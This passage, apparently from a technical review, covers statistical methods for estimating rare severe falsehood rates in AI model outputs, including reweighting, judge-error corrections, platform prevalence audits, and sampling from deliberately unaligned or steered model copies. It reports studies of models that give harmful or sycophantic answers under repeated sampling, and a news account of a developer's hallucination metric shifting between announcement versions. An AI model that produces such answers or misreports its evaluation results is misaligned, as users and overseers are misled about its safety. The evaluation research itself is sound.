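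The auditor can do slightly better by subtracting a probability instead of a yes-or-no label, for instance 4.3% for an unflagged alarm, which brings the figure to 26. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) takes this approach. It uses earlier models' results to predict a new model's chance of answering each benchmark question correctly, adds a weighted correction for the prediction errors, and updates the predictions after every label. It draws a fixed share of the questions uniformly at random.

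The figure of 26 depends on the cheap judge also catching 90% of the falsehoods in answers to unflagged queries. If it catches only half of those, the figure falls to 7.6. The method also requires the model to answer all 10 million queries in the log and the cheap judge to label every answer. Using a random million of the queries instead would add only about a quarter to the variance.

Errors were common in Ashouritaklimi and colleagues' experiments, and subtracting the predictions helped. They ran 1,000 trials with 500 labels each on four numerical data sets and two image collections. Their method beat random sampling, LURE and the surrogate-only estimate in almost every case. Random sampling beat LURE on both image collections, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses badly. They tried fixed values of λ, and they also tried estimating λ from the labels, which introduces a small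 bias that fades as labels accumulate. In simulations from *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), a similar tuning rule moved λ toward 1 for a perfect judge and toward 0 for an uninformative one.

### Too few finds to learn from

Most of these experiments measure an average loss that many items contribute to. The rarest category in Berrada and colleagues' four main tasks was hate speech, at 11% of sentences. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) reviews the work on learned proposals and prediction-based corrections and notes that none of it covers a rare yes-or-no event.

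A surrogate must be trained on answers both with and without severe falsehoods. If 1 answer in 4,000 contains a severe falsehood, a first batch of 500 random checks has an 88% chance of finding none. Checking 500 flagged queries instead would find about five, but the surrogate would then learn mainly about queries the auditor already knew to be risky.

Redirecting the sample as labels come in gains little. Suppose the labels reveal that 5% of the flagged queries, perhaps those about children's doses, produce half of the flagged errors. Shifting the sample toward those queries makes each check as informative as 3.3 random checks, up from 3.1. Most of the remaining variance comes from unflagged queries, where most audits find no errors to learn from.

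A run of clean answers can also lead the surrogate to predict a falsehood rate of zero for unflagged queries, and the auditor would then stop sampling them, even though they make up 98% of the population. A rough guess at the unflagged rate works nearly as well as the true rate, so the auditor can start with a guess, adjust it slowly as labels come in, and keep the minimum selection probability in place throughout.

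The evidence that redirecting the sample helps with rare events is better when something other than the labels shows where those events are. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) evaluates classifiers on tasks where the class of interest may be one item in a million, such as finding records in two databases that refer to the same person. Its method revises the proposal after each batch of labels, and was better than or competitive with four alternatives in six of seven test cases. But the method's surrogate can start from the classifiers' scores, which may already point to most of the likely matches, whereas a language model's confidence is a much poorer guide to its severe falsehoods.

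*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measures failure rates as low as a few in 100,000 with 1,024 labels. The method chooses its proposal distribution with an unlabelled scan before it uses any labels. Direct sampling with the same number of labels found no failures for most targets. But where the proposal covered the failures poorly, the weighted estimates were far too low, or far too high when a single rare failure was sampled.

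### Intervals and early stopping

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also provide confidence intervals, assuming that the estimate's errors follow a bell curve when there are enough labels. In their tests, the intervals reached the intended 90% coverage. Berrada and colleagues instead estimate the size of a single audit's error by resampling its weighted losses. Their 95% intervals for that error contained the true value 88% of the time.

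When rare errors carry large weights, the estimate doesn't follow the bell curve that a standard 95% interval relies on. With an even split of 10,000 checks in the two-group audit, the interval contains the true rate only about two-thirds of the time, because most audits find no unflagged errors.

Stopping early is a separate problem because it can raise the chance of wrongly declaring a model safe, even in a random sample. Suppose the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, and an auditor who can check up to 10,000 answers recalculates the usual 95% upper limit after each one. The auditor plans to stop and declare the model safe as soon as the limit falls below 1 in 1,000. A single calculation at a fixed sample size would wrongly clear the model at most 5% of the time, but recalculating after every answer raises that chance to about 12%.

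A *confidence sequence* allows the sample to be redirected during the audit. It is a series of intervals, one after each check, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. *RiLACS* (2021), a paper on election audits, gives a stopping rule in which the auditor certifies a claim as soon as every rate in the current interval is consistent with it.

Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, build such sequences from imaginary bets. For each candidate rate r, the auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets against r being the true rate. Ignoring the shrinking of the pool, each check multiplies the stake by

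1 + b(w f − r),

where b, the size and direction of the bet, may depend only on earlier results and must never let the stake fall below zero. If r is the true rate, the bet is fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore reject any r whose stake reaches 20, at any time, and the remaining values form the interval.

An auditor who samples at random and always bets the maximum needs about 3,000 clean answers to reject a rate of 1 in 1,000, the same number as under the rule of three. But a single severe falsehood loses the entire stake. An auditor who bets half the maximum needs about 6,000 clean answers, plus about 1,400 more for each severe falsehood.

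Large weights slow this down, because the largest possible weight limits the bet. Even with the maximum bet and no severe falsehoods, rejecting a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 5,900 checks under an even split and about 294,000 if flagged queries get 99% of the checks. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) identifies the same effect and mixes uniform draws into its adaptive schemes to reduce it. On some of the paper's synthetic data sets, uniform sampling alone gave narrower intervals than the adaptive schemes.

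Shekhar and colleagues designed their audit method for accountants who have an AI system's guess at how far each transaction is misstated. They use the guess as a control variate and learn its coefficient from earlier checks, so a useless guess soon has little effect on the estimate. Their simulated audits stop once the interval is 5 percentage points wide or less. An interval that wide may suit a company's accounts, but it can't distinguish a severe falsehood rate of 1 in 4,000 from one of 1 in 40. An auditor of language models would do better to stop when the interval lies entirely above or below a rate chosen in advance.

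## What have internet platforms learned from measuring rare violations this way?

YouTube and Pinterest use importance sampling to estimate how often people see content that breaks their rules. The task resembles auditing an AI system for falsehoods because violations are rare, reviewing content is expensive, and a score computed beforehand roughly indicates where the violations are. Running such a system every day exposes problems that don't show up in small experiments.

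### YouTube: fresh estimates from human reviews

The most detailed public account of YouTube's method, by Liu, in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, dates from 2019. A classifier, a program trained on labelled examples, gives each video v a score s. From past reviews, the team estimates g(s), the fraction of videos with that score that break the rules. It then samples videos in proportion to

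p(v) √g(s),

where p(v) can be the video's share of all views. This is the square-root rule, with g(s) as the estimated risk. Human raters review the sampled videos.

Liu favours a variant of the weighted mean called *post-stratification*. The team sorts videos into score bands, calculates the violation rate in each band from the reviews completed there, and averages the rates using each band's known share of views:

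R̂ = Σ P(b) · k_b/n_b,

where band b has a share P(b) of the views and n_b completed reviews, k_b of which found violations.

Post-stratification helps when some reviews arrive late. Suppose the two-group audit splits its budget evenly, and the experts have finished checking all 5,000 flagged answers but only half of the 5,000 unflagged ones. Dividing the weighted sum by the 7,500 finished checks would make the estimate 20% too high on average. Post-stratification avoids this bias if, within each group, the unfinished answers are no more likely to be false than the finished ones. Liu points out that violating videos may take longer to verify, in which case the only safe course is to wait. False medical claims could easily take longer to verify too.

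The classifier's scores also caused problems. Developers often train such a classifier on data with extra violations, so its scores aren't true probabilities, and the team has to convert them using past reviews. If those reviews found no violations in a low-score band, its estimated rate is zero, and the rule would stop sampling it. Uploaders also learn what the classifier detects and change their videos accordingly. Liu suggests giving recent reviews more influence and using a defensive mixture, which takes 10% to 50% of the draws from the target distribution.

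Standard confidence intervals also performed poorly in simulations resembling YouTube's data until the sample reached about 100,000 videos. In a simpler example with 1,000 videos, samples with no violations in the low-risk band understated the standard error by 40% on average. For its own data, the team chose the Wilson interval, a method designed for small counts, in a version adapted to score bands.

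Overall, the method more than tripled the number of violations in the sample and made the interval over 30% narrower. A random sample would need about twice as many reviews to narrow the interval that much, so the gain in precision was smaller than the gain in violations found.

Barnett (2021), in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, reviewed a later version of the system. Google commissioned and paid for the review. By then YouTube was sampling thousands of views a day from five groups: four score bands and one group for videos with no score yet. Each day it reset the sample sizes using violation rates from the previous 90 days. For the first quarter of 2021 it estimated that 0.18% of views went to violating videos, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points. (The review's conclusion gives the rate itself as 0.01%, apparently by confusing it with the margin.)

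Barnett also tested the design on an invented population with a violation rate of 0.2%. The safest group has 80% of the views and a fifth of the violations, and YouTube's rule gives it just over half of the 4,000 reviews. The standard deviation of the estimate is 0.054 percentage points, compared with 0.071 for a random sample, so each review is as informative as about 1.7 random ones. Doubling the number of score bands lowers the standard deviation only to 0.052. In the two-group audit, the unflagged group also has a fifth of the severe falsehoods, but the other four-fifths are in only 2% of the queries. The best split therefore makes each check as informative as 3.1 random ones.

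Barnett strongly endorsed the method but didn't evaluate the classifier or the quality of the human reviews, and had no access to the underlying data. The margin of error accounts only for chance in which videos were sampled. If raters wrongly flagged 1 acceptable video in 10,000, they would add 0.01 percentage points to the estimate, as much as the entire margin. Liu assumes that raters are always right.

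### Pinterest: daily estimates from a language model

Pinterest replaced most of the human reviewers with a language model that can also read images. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run daily for over a year. Each item gets a sampling weight

w = Cᵛ (sᵞ + ε),

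where C is its number of views that day, s is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models, and ε is a small positive number that keeps every item eligible. (This w is not an importance weight.) In production, the exponents ν and γ are both 1, so an item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its views times its score. Items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median.

With tens of millions of items a day, the program has to draw the sample in a single pass. For each item, it picks a random number U between 0 and 1 and computes −log(U)/w, where w is the item's weight. It keeps the items with the smallest results. Items with larger weights tend to get smaller results, so they enter the sample more often.

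Let Y be 1 for an item that the language model labels as a violation and 0 for any other. The estimated share of views that go to violations is

R̂ = Σ (C Y/q) / Σ (C/q),

where q is the item's selection probability on a single draw. The views almost cancel, leaving importance weights proportional to 1/s, so a popular item in the sample counts no more than an obscure one with the same score.

Before launching a measurement, Pinterest tests the language model on examples labelled by policy experts and compares its estimated rate with one based on majority votes of three human reviewers. After launch, people recheck a random part of each day's sample. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026), a companion paper on adult content, found that language models were about as good as a single non-expert reviewer but worse than the experts. Dobi and colleagues report that a majority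 vote of three language-model labels came within 2 points of a single reviewer on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Individual models differed considerably, and on one policy the share of violations they caught ranged from 14 points below the human reviewer's to 4 points above it.

Sampling by score as well as views raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. The language model also made labelling more than ten times cheaper. The system can detect week-to-week changes of 6.0% in the first area's violation rate with 50,000 labels a day, 6.5% in the second's with 100,000, and 5.0% in the third's with 10,000.

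Pinterest doesn't disclose the violation rates, but these figures can be used to estimate rough lower limits for them. Oversampling can raise precision by at most the factor by which it raises the share of violations in the sample. If the two sets of figures describe the same settings, the violation rates must be at least about 0.2%, 0.05% and 0.8%. The second lower limit is twice the rate in the two-group audit, and the policy area it applies to gets 100,000 labels every day.

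Raising γ too far can make the estimate less precise. In a simulated population where 0.5% of items break the rules, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by 46%, about as much as labeling 3.4 times as many items would. At γ = 4, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. Dobi and colleagues attribute this to the ratio becoming unstable when a few items carry extreme weights. Harmless items with very low scores can make the denominator vary widely.

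Pinterest already knows its total views, so it could divide by that number instead of an estimate. By the variance formula, this would make γ = 4 more precise than γ = 1 in the artificial population, where violations are almost never scored as safe. That might happen much more often with a real score. An auditor with a complete log should also divide by the known total, or set the number of checks in each group beforehand.

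In another simulation, using a worse score kept the bias below 0.3% but widened the interval by up to 63%. When Pinterest updates its safety models, it runs the measurement with both the old and new scores and checks that the estimates agree. An auditor could do the same with two risk scores, and a difference too large to be explained by chance would suggest a mistake in the saved probabilities.

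### What carries over to falsehoods

An auditor of AI falsehoods can use the same weighting as the platforms, and the same safeguards against late reviews, zero estimates and changes in the score. But the auditor would probably save less than the platforms did, because platforms have three advantages.

Auditors of severe falsehoods may have less accurate scores to guide their sampling than platforms do. Platforms train their classifiers on large numbers of past violations, and even then YouTube's sampling was only about as precise as random sampling with twice as many reviews. An auditor may have only a few dozen examples, from models that the developer has since replaced. Outside auditors also usually lack a complete log to sample from.

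Platforms can also label an item once and apply the result to all its views, so a video with a million views needs only one review. But a label on a chatbot's reply applies only to that reply.

Finally, a reviewer can usually tell whether a picture is pornographic by looking at it, but has to check a dose stated by an AI system against outside evidence. Pinterest's language models fall short of experts even on the easier task. Pinterest's false alarms are also mostly borderline content, so even an inflated violation rate reflects content that users would rather not see. A judge of falsehoods may flag true statements that it couldn't verify, which would inflate the rate with statements that harm nobody.

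Even with a good judge, rates are comparable only if the definition of a violation stays the same. Google's *Transparency Report* warns that YouTube's rate will rise if the rules expand to cover new kinds of content. YouTube has since attributed a slight increase in 2025 to stricter rules on online gambling. If an auditor revises the severity scale between evaluating two models, the judge should relabel the old model's answers under the new scale before anyone compares the rates.

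### When false alarms outnumber falsehoods

Suppose a judge catches a fraction r of severe falsehoods and wrongly flags a fraction f of the other answers. The rate it reports is, on average,

R_J = rR + f(1 − R).

When severe falsehoods are rare, a judge's false positives can far outnumber its correct detections. If the true rate is 1 in 4,000, using a judge that catches 90% of severe falsehoods and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 other answers gives a measured rate of about 0.12%, about five times the true rate. More than 80% of the flagged answers are false positives.

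A monitor's most severe flags may all be false positives. For example, OpenAI's monitor for coding agents has assigned its top severity grade only by mistake or in synthetic tests.

Weighting doesn't change the average size of this bias, but it makes the bias harder to notice. The table shows the expected results when the same judge labels the 10,000 answers in the two-group audit, split evenly between the groups.

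| | Flagged queries | Unflagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Severe falsehoods caught | 45 | 0.2 |
| False alarms | 5 | 5 |
| Rate contributed by falsehoods caught | 0.018% | 0.004% |
| Rate contributed by false alarms | 0.002% | 0.098% |

The judge is right about 45 of its 55 alarms, or 82%, but its precision is only 18% when the alarms are weighted in the same way as the rate. Each false alarm on an unflagged query counts as much as 49 on flagged queries, and the five in the unflagged group produce four-fifths of the estimate. The auditor should therefore use the weighted precision, because the unweighted figure alone might suggest that the estimated rate is only a little too high.

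If the auditor knows r and f, solving the equation for R removes the bias:

R = (R_J − f)/(r − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) applies the same relationship to the pass mark of a test. To show that a model's true rate is below 1 in 4,000, an auditor using this judge would need to show a reported rate below 0.122%. A model that never produced a severe falsehood would still have a reported rate of 0.1%, only about 0.022 percentage points lower than a model that just fails.

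The correction also requires an extremely precise estimate of f. If f is 0.10% and the auditor estimates it at 0.11%, the corrected rate falls by almost half. To keep the standard error from this source to 10% of the true rate, the auditor would need a validation set of about 2 million answers that experts had confirmed as free of severe falsehoods. Typical validation sets are far smaller. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), for example, uses a model to find pregnant people in police crash reports. The model raised no false alarms on 27 true negatives, but by the rule of three, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 11%.

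The false-alarm rate may also differ between groups. Suppose the judge wrongly marks 1 in 100 acceptable answers to flagged queries as falsehoods, but only 1 in 1,000 acceptable answers to unflagged queries. In the evenly split sample, its unweighted false-alarm rate is about 0.55%. The reported rate is 0.14%, so subtracting 0.55% would give a negative rate of falsehoods. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by drawing the validation answers with the same sampling probabilities as the main sample and applying the same weights.

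### Rechecking alarms by hand

All false alarms are among the answers the judge flagged, so experts can remove them by rechecking a few dozen answers, without knowing f. Pinterest does a version of this when a rate moves enough to trigger an alert. It relabels the sampled items and sends experts the positives that most influence the estimate.

In the two-group audit, having experts recheck only the five or so alarms on unflagged queries removes 98% of the bias from false alarms. The average estimate falls from 0.122% to 0.0244%, close to the true 0.0249%. The match is partly luck, because the remaining false alarms on flagged queries roughly offset the falsehoods that the judge missed. If the experts also recheck the other 50 alarms, the average falls to 0.0224%, which is 10% too low.

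An auditor should decide which alarms to recheck before seeing any estimate. Pinterest's rule suits a daily series in which people investigate sudden changes. But an auditor who compared two models and rechecked only surprisingly high rates would remove false alarms from the high estimate and leave them in an estimate that was low by chance.

Rechecking the outputs that the judge flagged doesn't find the falsehoods it missed. Dobi and colleagues tune their prompts mainly to avoid false alarms, because misses can lower the estimated rate by at most 100%, while false alarms can multiply it many times. That makes sense for tracking a trend, but in a safety audit, an estimate that is 80% too low may be more dangerous than one that is several times too high.

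If experts will recheck every alarm anyway, the auditor can choose a judge that flags answers more readily. A judge that catches 99% of severe falsehoods and wrongly flags 1 in 100 other answers would raise about 150 alarms instead of 55. After the recheck, the estimate would be only 1% too low on average.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in conversations with AI agents that handle transactions. In one part of the study, the judge flagged nothing, so the Rogan–Gladen formula couldn't recover the defect rate, and there were no flagged conversations to recheck.

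The remaining option is for experts to check some of the answers that the judge passed. *PinSieve* (2026), another Pinterest system, does this by having people audit a random sample of the content that a model approved automatically. The system then weights the violations they find. It limits extreme weights, which makes the estimated miss rate steadier but usually too low.

Misses are so rare that such a check can easily find none. In the two-group audit, the original judge would pass about 4,950 flagged answers, including five severe falsehoods. An expert who read 500 of them would find no falsehoods about 60% of the time, and each one found would count as ten in the estimate. In *Counting the Uncounted*, the validation sample contained only one missed case, with a weight of 4.9.

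### No published rate for falsehoods

No AI developer or outside auditor appears to have published a falsehood rate estimated from a deliberately skewed sample that was reweighted to match ordinary use. OpenAI replays conversations to estimate rates for real traffic, but it samples them uniformly. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from 2025, reports at least one major incorrect claim in 4.8% of responses from gpt-5-thinking and 22.0% of those from the older o3. The chart shows no weighting, and even a 4.8% error rate is high enough to measure with a modest random sample.

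Outsiders can't calculate a reweighted rate from the hallucination figures that OpenAI publishes for newer models, because OpenAI doesn't publish each test item's probability of selection. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that one such figure for GPT-6 Astra changed from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% across versions of the launch announcement in little more than a day. OpenAI attributed the changes in its published results to fixes and normal variation between runs. Researchers at Stanford told Forlini that the system card didn't give the number of test items.

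The closest published example is a study of software add-ons for AI agents. *Agent Skills in the Wild* found security flaws in 38.7% of the sampled packages, and weighting lowered the estimate to 27.3%. An automated scan of the full collection gave 26.1%. Flaws this common can be measured without rare-event sampling, but the unweighted figure was still too high, exceeding the weighted estimate by about two-fifths.

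## Can the method measure a false answer that one question draws once in thousands of tries?

An auditor can skew the sample of answers as well as the sample of questions. Suppose users ask a chatbot the same question about a child's dose 100,000 times a month, and 1 answer in 10,000 contains a severe falsehood. That is about ten dangerous answers a month, but an auditor who simply repeated the question would need about a million answers to measure the rate to within 10%. The auditor can instead collect answers from an altered copy of the model that makes the error more often, then weight each answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the altered copy's.

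Failures this rare may affect many requests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues gave five small models 313 requests for harmful help. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with its usual randomness, 74% drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of the increase may come from errors by the judge that labeled the answers. In such a test, a judge that wrongly flags an average of 1 answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests as harmful even if every answer were safe.

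### Weighting a whole answer

A language model writes an answer y as a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It picks each token at random, with probabilities that depend on everything before it, so the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If p is the model under audit and q is the altered copy, the weight of an answer to query x is

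w(y) = p(y | x)/q(y | x) = [p(y₁ | x)/q(y₁ | x)] · [p(y₂ | x, y₁)/q(y₂ | x, y₁)] · …,

with one ratio for each token. The average of w(y)f over answers from the copy is an unbiased estimate of θ(x), for the same reason as with queries, as long as the copy can write every false answer that the original can.

Small differences between the two models accumulate over a long answer. Suppose their probabilities for each token typically differ by 10% either way. The weights then typically vary by a factor of about 4 either way over 200 tokens, and about 24 over 1,000 tokens. If the differences are independent, 10,000 answers of 200 tokens have an effective sample size of about 1,350, while at 1,000 tokens a handful of answers account for nearly all the total weight.

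Chatterjee and Diaconis's threshold for the required sample, e^D, also grows exponentially with answer length, because D is the sum of the divergences at each token. Differences of 10% add about 0.005 to D per token, so the threshold is about 3 answers at 200 tokens, 150 at 1,000 and nearly 500 million at 4,000. Their theorem also shows that with far fewer answers than the threshold, the estimate is nearly always too low.

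The weights don't all have to be close to 1. They only have to be similar among the false answers, since the others contribute nothing to the estimate. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance accordingly. Let r be the share of the copy's answers that are false, and let χ² measure how unevenly the copy raises the probabilities of different false answers. With n answers,

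Var(θ̂) = (θ²/n) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

The first term falls as false answers become more common in the sample, and the second falls as their weights become more alike. Suppose the original model's error rate is 1 in 10,000 and the copy's is 1 in 2. If the copy raises every false answer's probability by the same factor, each of its answers is as informative as 10,000 from the original. If χ² is 100, each is only as informative as 50. If χ² is 5,000, the copy's answers are no more informative than the original's, even though the copy makes the error 5,000 times as often.

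The unevenness can also be missing from the sample. Suppose the original model sometimes misplaces a decimal point in the dose or confuses two drugs, but the copy almost always misplaces the decimal point. The sample would then contain many false answers with similar weights, and the estimate would look precise but omit the answers that confuse the drugs. Yang and colleagues warn that one cannot tell from the observed weights whether the sample covers every form of the error.

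### Answers from a more error-prone copy

Angell and colleagues make the copy by comparing the model's internal activity when it shows a fault with its activity when it doesn't, then shifting the activity toward the faulty pattern as the model writes. Two adjustments keep the copy close to the original. One blends the original model's probabilities into the copy's at every token, and the other switches back to the original model after a set number of tokens, so the ratios for the remaining tokens are all 1. They choose the strength of the shift by testing it on some of the questions.

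Blending at every token guarantees that the copy can write anything the original can, but it barely limits the weights. With an equal blend, each token's ratio is at most 2, so a 100-token answer could still have a weight of up to 2¹⁰⁰. A defensive mixture of whole answers gives a much tighter limit. If the auditor draws half of the answers entirely from the original model and the rest from the copy, and uses the average of the two models' probabilities as q(y | x), no weight can exceed 2.

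The tests closest to an audit of falsehoods measured hallucination and *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Angell and colleagues tested two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 20 leading questions for each fault. One question asked about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist. A larger language model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the fault and for coherence, and an answer counted as showing the fault if both scores were at least 50. For comparison, the researchers estimated each question's rate of such answers from 10,000 ordinary answers.

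At every sample size, the reweighted estimates were at least as close to those reference rates as the estimates from direct sampling. Across all their tests, including the harmful requests, Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling. The gain was smaller for hallucination than for sycophancy because both models hallucinated much more often on these questions, and direct sampling needs fewer answers to measure common errors.

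The evidence is weaker for the rates that matter most. Angell and colleagues say that 500 answers are enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, but a reference sample of 10,000 ordinary answers contains only one such event on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. In the tests on harmful requests, they left out requests whose reference rate was zero. A reference sample ten times as large would test the method better.

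They acknowledge several other limits. The method needs access to the model's weights, which outside auditors of commercial models rarely have. The judge can be wrong, and in the hallucination test it was given only the question and the answer, so it had to rely on its own knowledge. The question sets were small, and the questions were deliberately leading because an ordinary question's chance of a hallucinated answer would have been too small to check by direct sampling. The tests did not include conversations or models that reason before answering. For a reasoning model, the importance weight has to cover the reasoning as well as the answer, which can add thousands of ratios to the product.

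Yang and colleagues train the copy instead of shifting its activity, and measure much rarer events. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, they report an average gain of more than 800-fold over direct sampling, after accounting for training. In each case, the event was that a particular token appeared in text from a small model such as GPT-2, chosen because the true probability can be calculated precisely. Training could therefore target that token directly, but nobody can list in advance the tokens that make an answer false. Even with a known token, about one in twenty estimates on GPT-2 was off by a factor of 16 or more when each estimate used 128 answers.

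### Sampling without a second model

An auditor can also skew the sample using only the model under audit. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) do this with *Markov chain sampling*, which repeatedly revises an answer. They cut the answer at a random point, have the model rewrite the rest, and compare the two versions on a numerical score. They keep the new version if it scores higher. If it scores lower, they keep it with a probability that shrinks as the drop grows. The resulting chain of answers favours high scores by a known rule, so they can correct for the skew afterwards.

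Dorman and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a tiny model that writes children's stories, and asked how often it produces text that is very hard to read. Both the chains and direct sampling used about 400 million tokens, but the chains could measure probabilities orders of magnitude smaller. When the researchers doubled the length of the chains, however, some of the rarest estimates changed by nearly 100%. They conclude that these estimates are probably right only to the order of magnitude.

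The method needs only the model's text, not its weights, but the auditor must be able to have the model continue a partial answer. It is harder to apply to falsehoods, because it needs a score that rises gradually as an answer approaches the rare event. Readability gives such a score, but an answer with the correct dose is not partway to one with a fatal dose. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on yes-or-no events, it found none with a probability below about 1 in 100,000.

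*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts *weighted ensemble* sampling from molecular physics to work on many partial answers at once. Suppose the model starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and after 20 tokens, five of them look likely to go wrong. The auditor replaces the five with 50 copies drawn from them, each with a weight of 0.05/50 = 0.001, and thins the other 95 to 50, each with a weight of 0.95/50 = 0.019. The model continues all 100, and the auditor regroups them at later checkpoints. The total weight of the false answers at the end is the estimated probability of a false answer.

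This works like oversampling risky queries, except that the risk score applies to the beginning of an answer. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the auditor groups the partial answers, but bad groupings make it imprecise. In their main test, another TinyStories model had a 1 in 80,000 chance of continuing a story with toxic text. Grouping first by the model's internal activity and later by a toxicity score made each answer as informative as up to 2.2 answers sampled directly. Using the toxicity score throughout made each answer as informative as 0.38 direct samples, and grouping at random made it as informative as 0.18.

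Liu and colleagues also ran Angell's method with the same number of answers. They don't report its gain over direct sampling, but the spread of its estimates over 40 runs implies that each answer was about 0.6 times as informative as one from direct sampling. The 10- to 20-fold saving therefore doesn't carry over to every model and prompt. In a second comparison, on three categories of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, the weighted ensemble's average estimates were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell's method. But two of the events had probabilities of 2.6% and 3.8%, far above one in thousands. By the formula for random samples, direct sampling with the same number of answers would typically have done as well or better in all three categories.

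With the weighted ensemble, an auditor can relabel the sampled answers if the definition of a severe falsehood becomes broader, because they all come from the original model. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made the target event about 6.6 times as common. The weighted ensemble's estimates stayed within about 14% of the reference rate. Estimates from two methods that skew the model's output, including Angell's, were about 60% too low because their samples contained few of the newly included answers.

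### Extrapolating from models that fail more often

Two other methods measure the failure rate where failures are common and extend the trend to where they are rare. *Logit-path extrapolation*, from May 2026, blends the token probabilities of the audited model with those of a less safe version. It measures the failure rate at several blends, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends that line to the unblended model. In a test with Qwen 3 4B, the method needed up to 30 times fewer answers than direct sampling to separate harmful requests that the model sometimes complied with from those it refused 100,000 times in a row. But sorting requests this way is easier than estimating their failure rates.

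*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, by Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, needs labels at only one point on the line. The method compares a model before and after safety training, and exaggerates the difference in reverse until failures are common. Let a be the amount of exaggeration and P(a) the failure rate. The slope of log P(a) equals the average, over the failures sampled at a, of how fast each one's log-probability changes with a. The researchers can calculate that from the token probabilities, so one batch of answers gives both the rate and the slope s, and the estimate for the target model, at exaggeration b, is

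P̂(b) = P̂(a) · e^(−(a − b)s).

In one example, 124 of 1,024 programs (12%) from the exaggerated model contained a security flaw, and the formula converts that share into rates thousands of times lower for the original models. Across 41 such targets, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts. All the targets were flaws that a program can check for automatically, in short pieces of code written by versions of Qwen3-8B.

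Reichherzer and colleagues also reweighted the same batches, so the unbiased reweighted estimates can be compared with extrapolation, which relies on a fitted slope. For longer pieces of code, the result depended on how many of the target model's failures also appeared in the exaggerated model's sample. When at least 90% did, the reweighted estimates were within a factor of 1.4 of the direct counts, while extrapolation was once five times too high. For one target where none did, the reweighted estimate was only 1.3% of the direct count, while extrapolation was 31% too high. Extrapolation isn't reliable in such cases either, since for another target it gave an eighth of the true count. An auditor wouldn't know which case applied, because measuring the overlap requires the large direct sample that the method is meant to avoid.

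| Method | Second model needed? | Unbiased? |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting an error-prone copy | Yes | Yes, if the copy can write every false answer |
| Weighted ensemble | No | Yes, with any grouping |
| Markov chain sampling | No | Only in the limit of very long chains |
| Logit-path extrapolation | Yes | No, it depends on a fitted line |
| Amplify, Locate, Estimate | Yes | No, it depends on a fitted slope, but its reweighted cross-check is unbiased |

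### From one question to a population rate

Even a perfect estimate for one question is a poor guide to a population of queries, because small changes in wording can greatly change the risk. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million in the original wording and 19% in the worst rewording. Direct sampling supported the general pattern. With 100 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of a set of original requests and to 61% of their worst rewordings.

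To estimate a population rate, the auditor samples in two stages, first drawing a query from the skewed query distribution and then drawing an answer from the error-prone copy. The two weights multiply:

R̂ = (1/n) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · [p(yᵢ | xᵢ)/q(yᵢ | xᵢ)] · fᵢ.

The overall estimate is unbiased even with one answer per query, so the auditor doesn't need an accurate θ for any single query. But the estimate for each query must be unbiased. If an extrapolation method tends to give estimates that are 30% too low, averaging over 10,000 queries gives a precise figure that is still 30% too low.

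Nobody appears to have tried the two stages together on real traffic. Angell and colleagues used a single copy for a whole set of questions, but those questions all tested the same fault, and one copy may not suit a log that mixes drug doses with tax law. They say that testing on ordinary traffic would be a valuable next step, and for now they use their per-question estimates to predict the worst risk among unseen questions. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the second stage by removing the randomness from the answers and searching only over prompts.

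### More questions or more answers to each?

If the auditor draws n queries at random from the population and checks m answers to each, the variance of the estimated rate has two parts:

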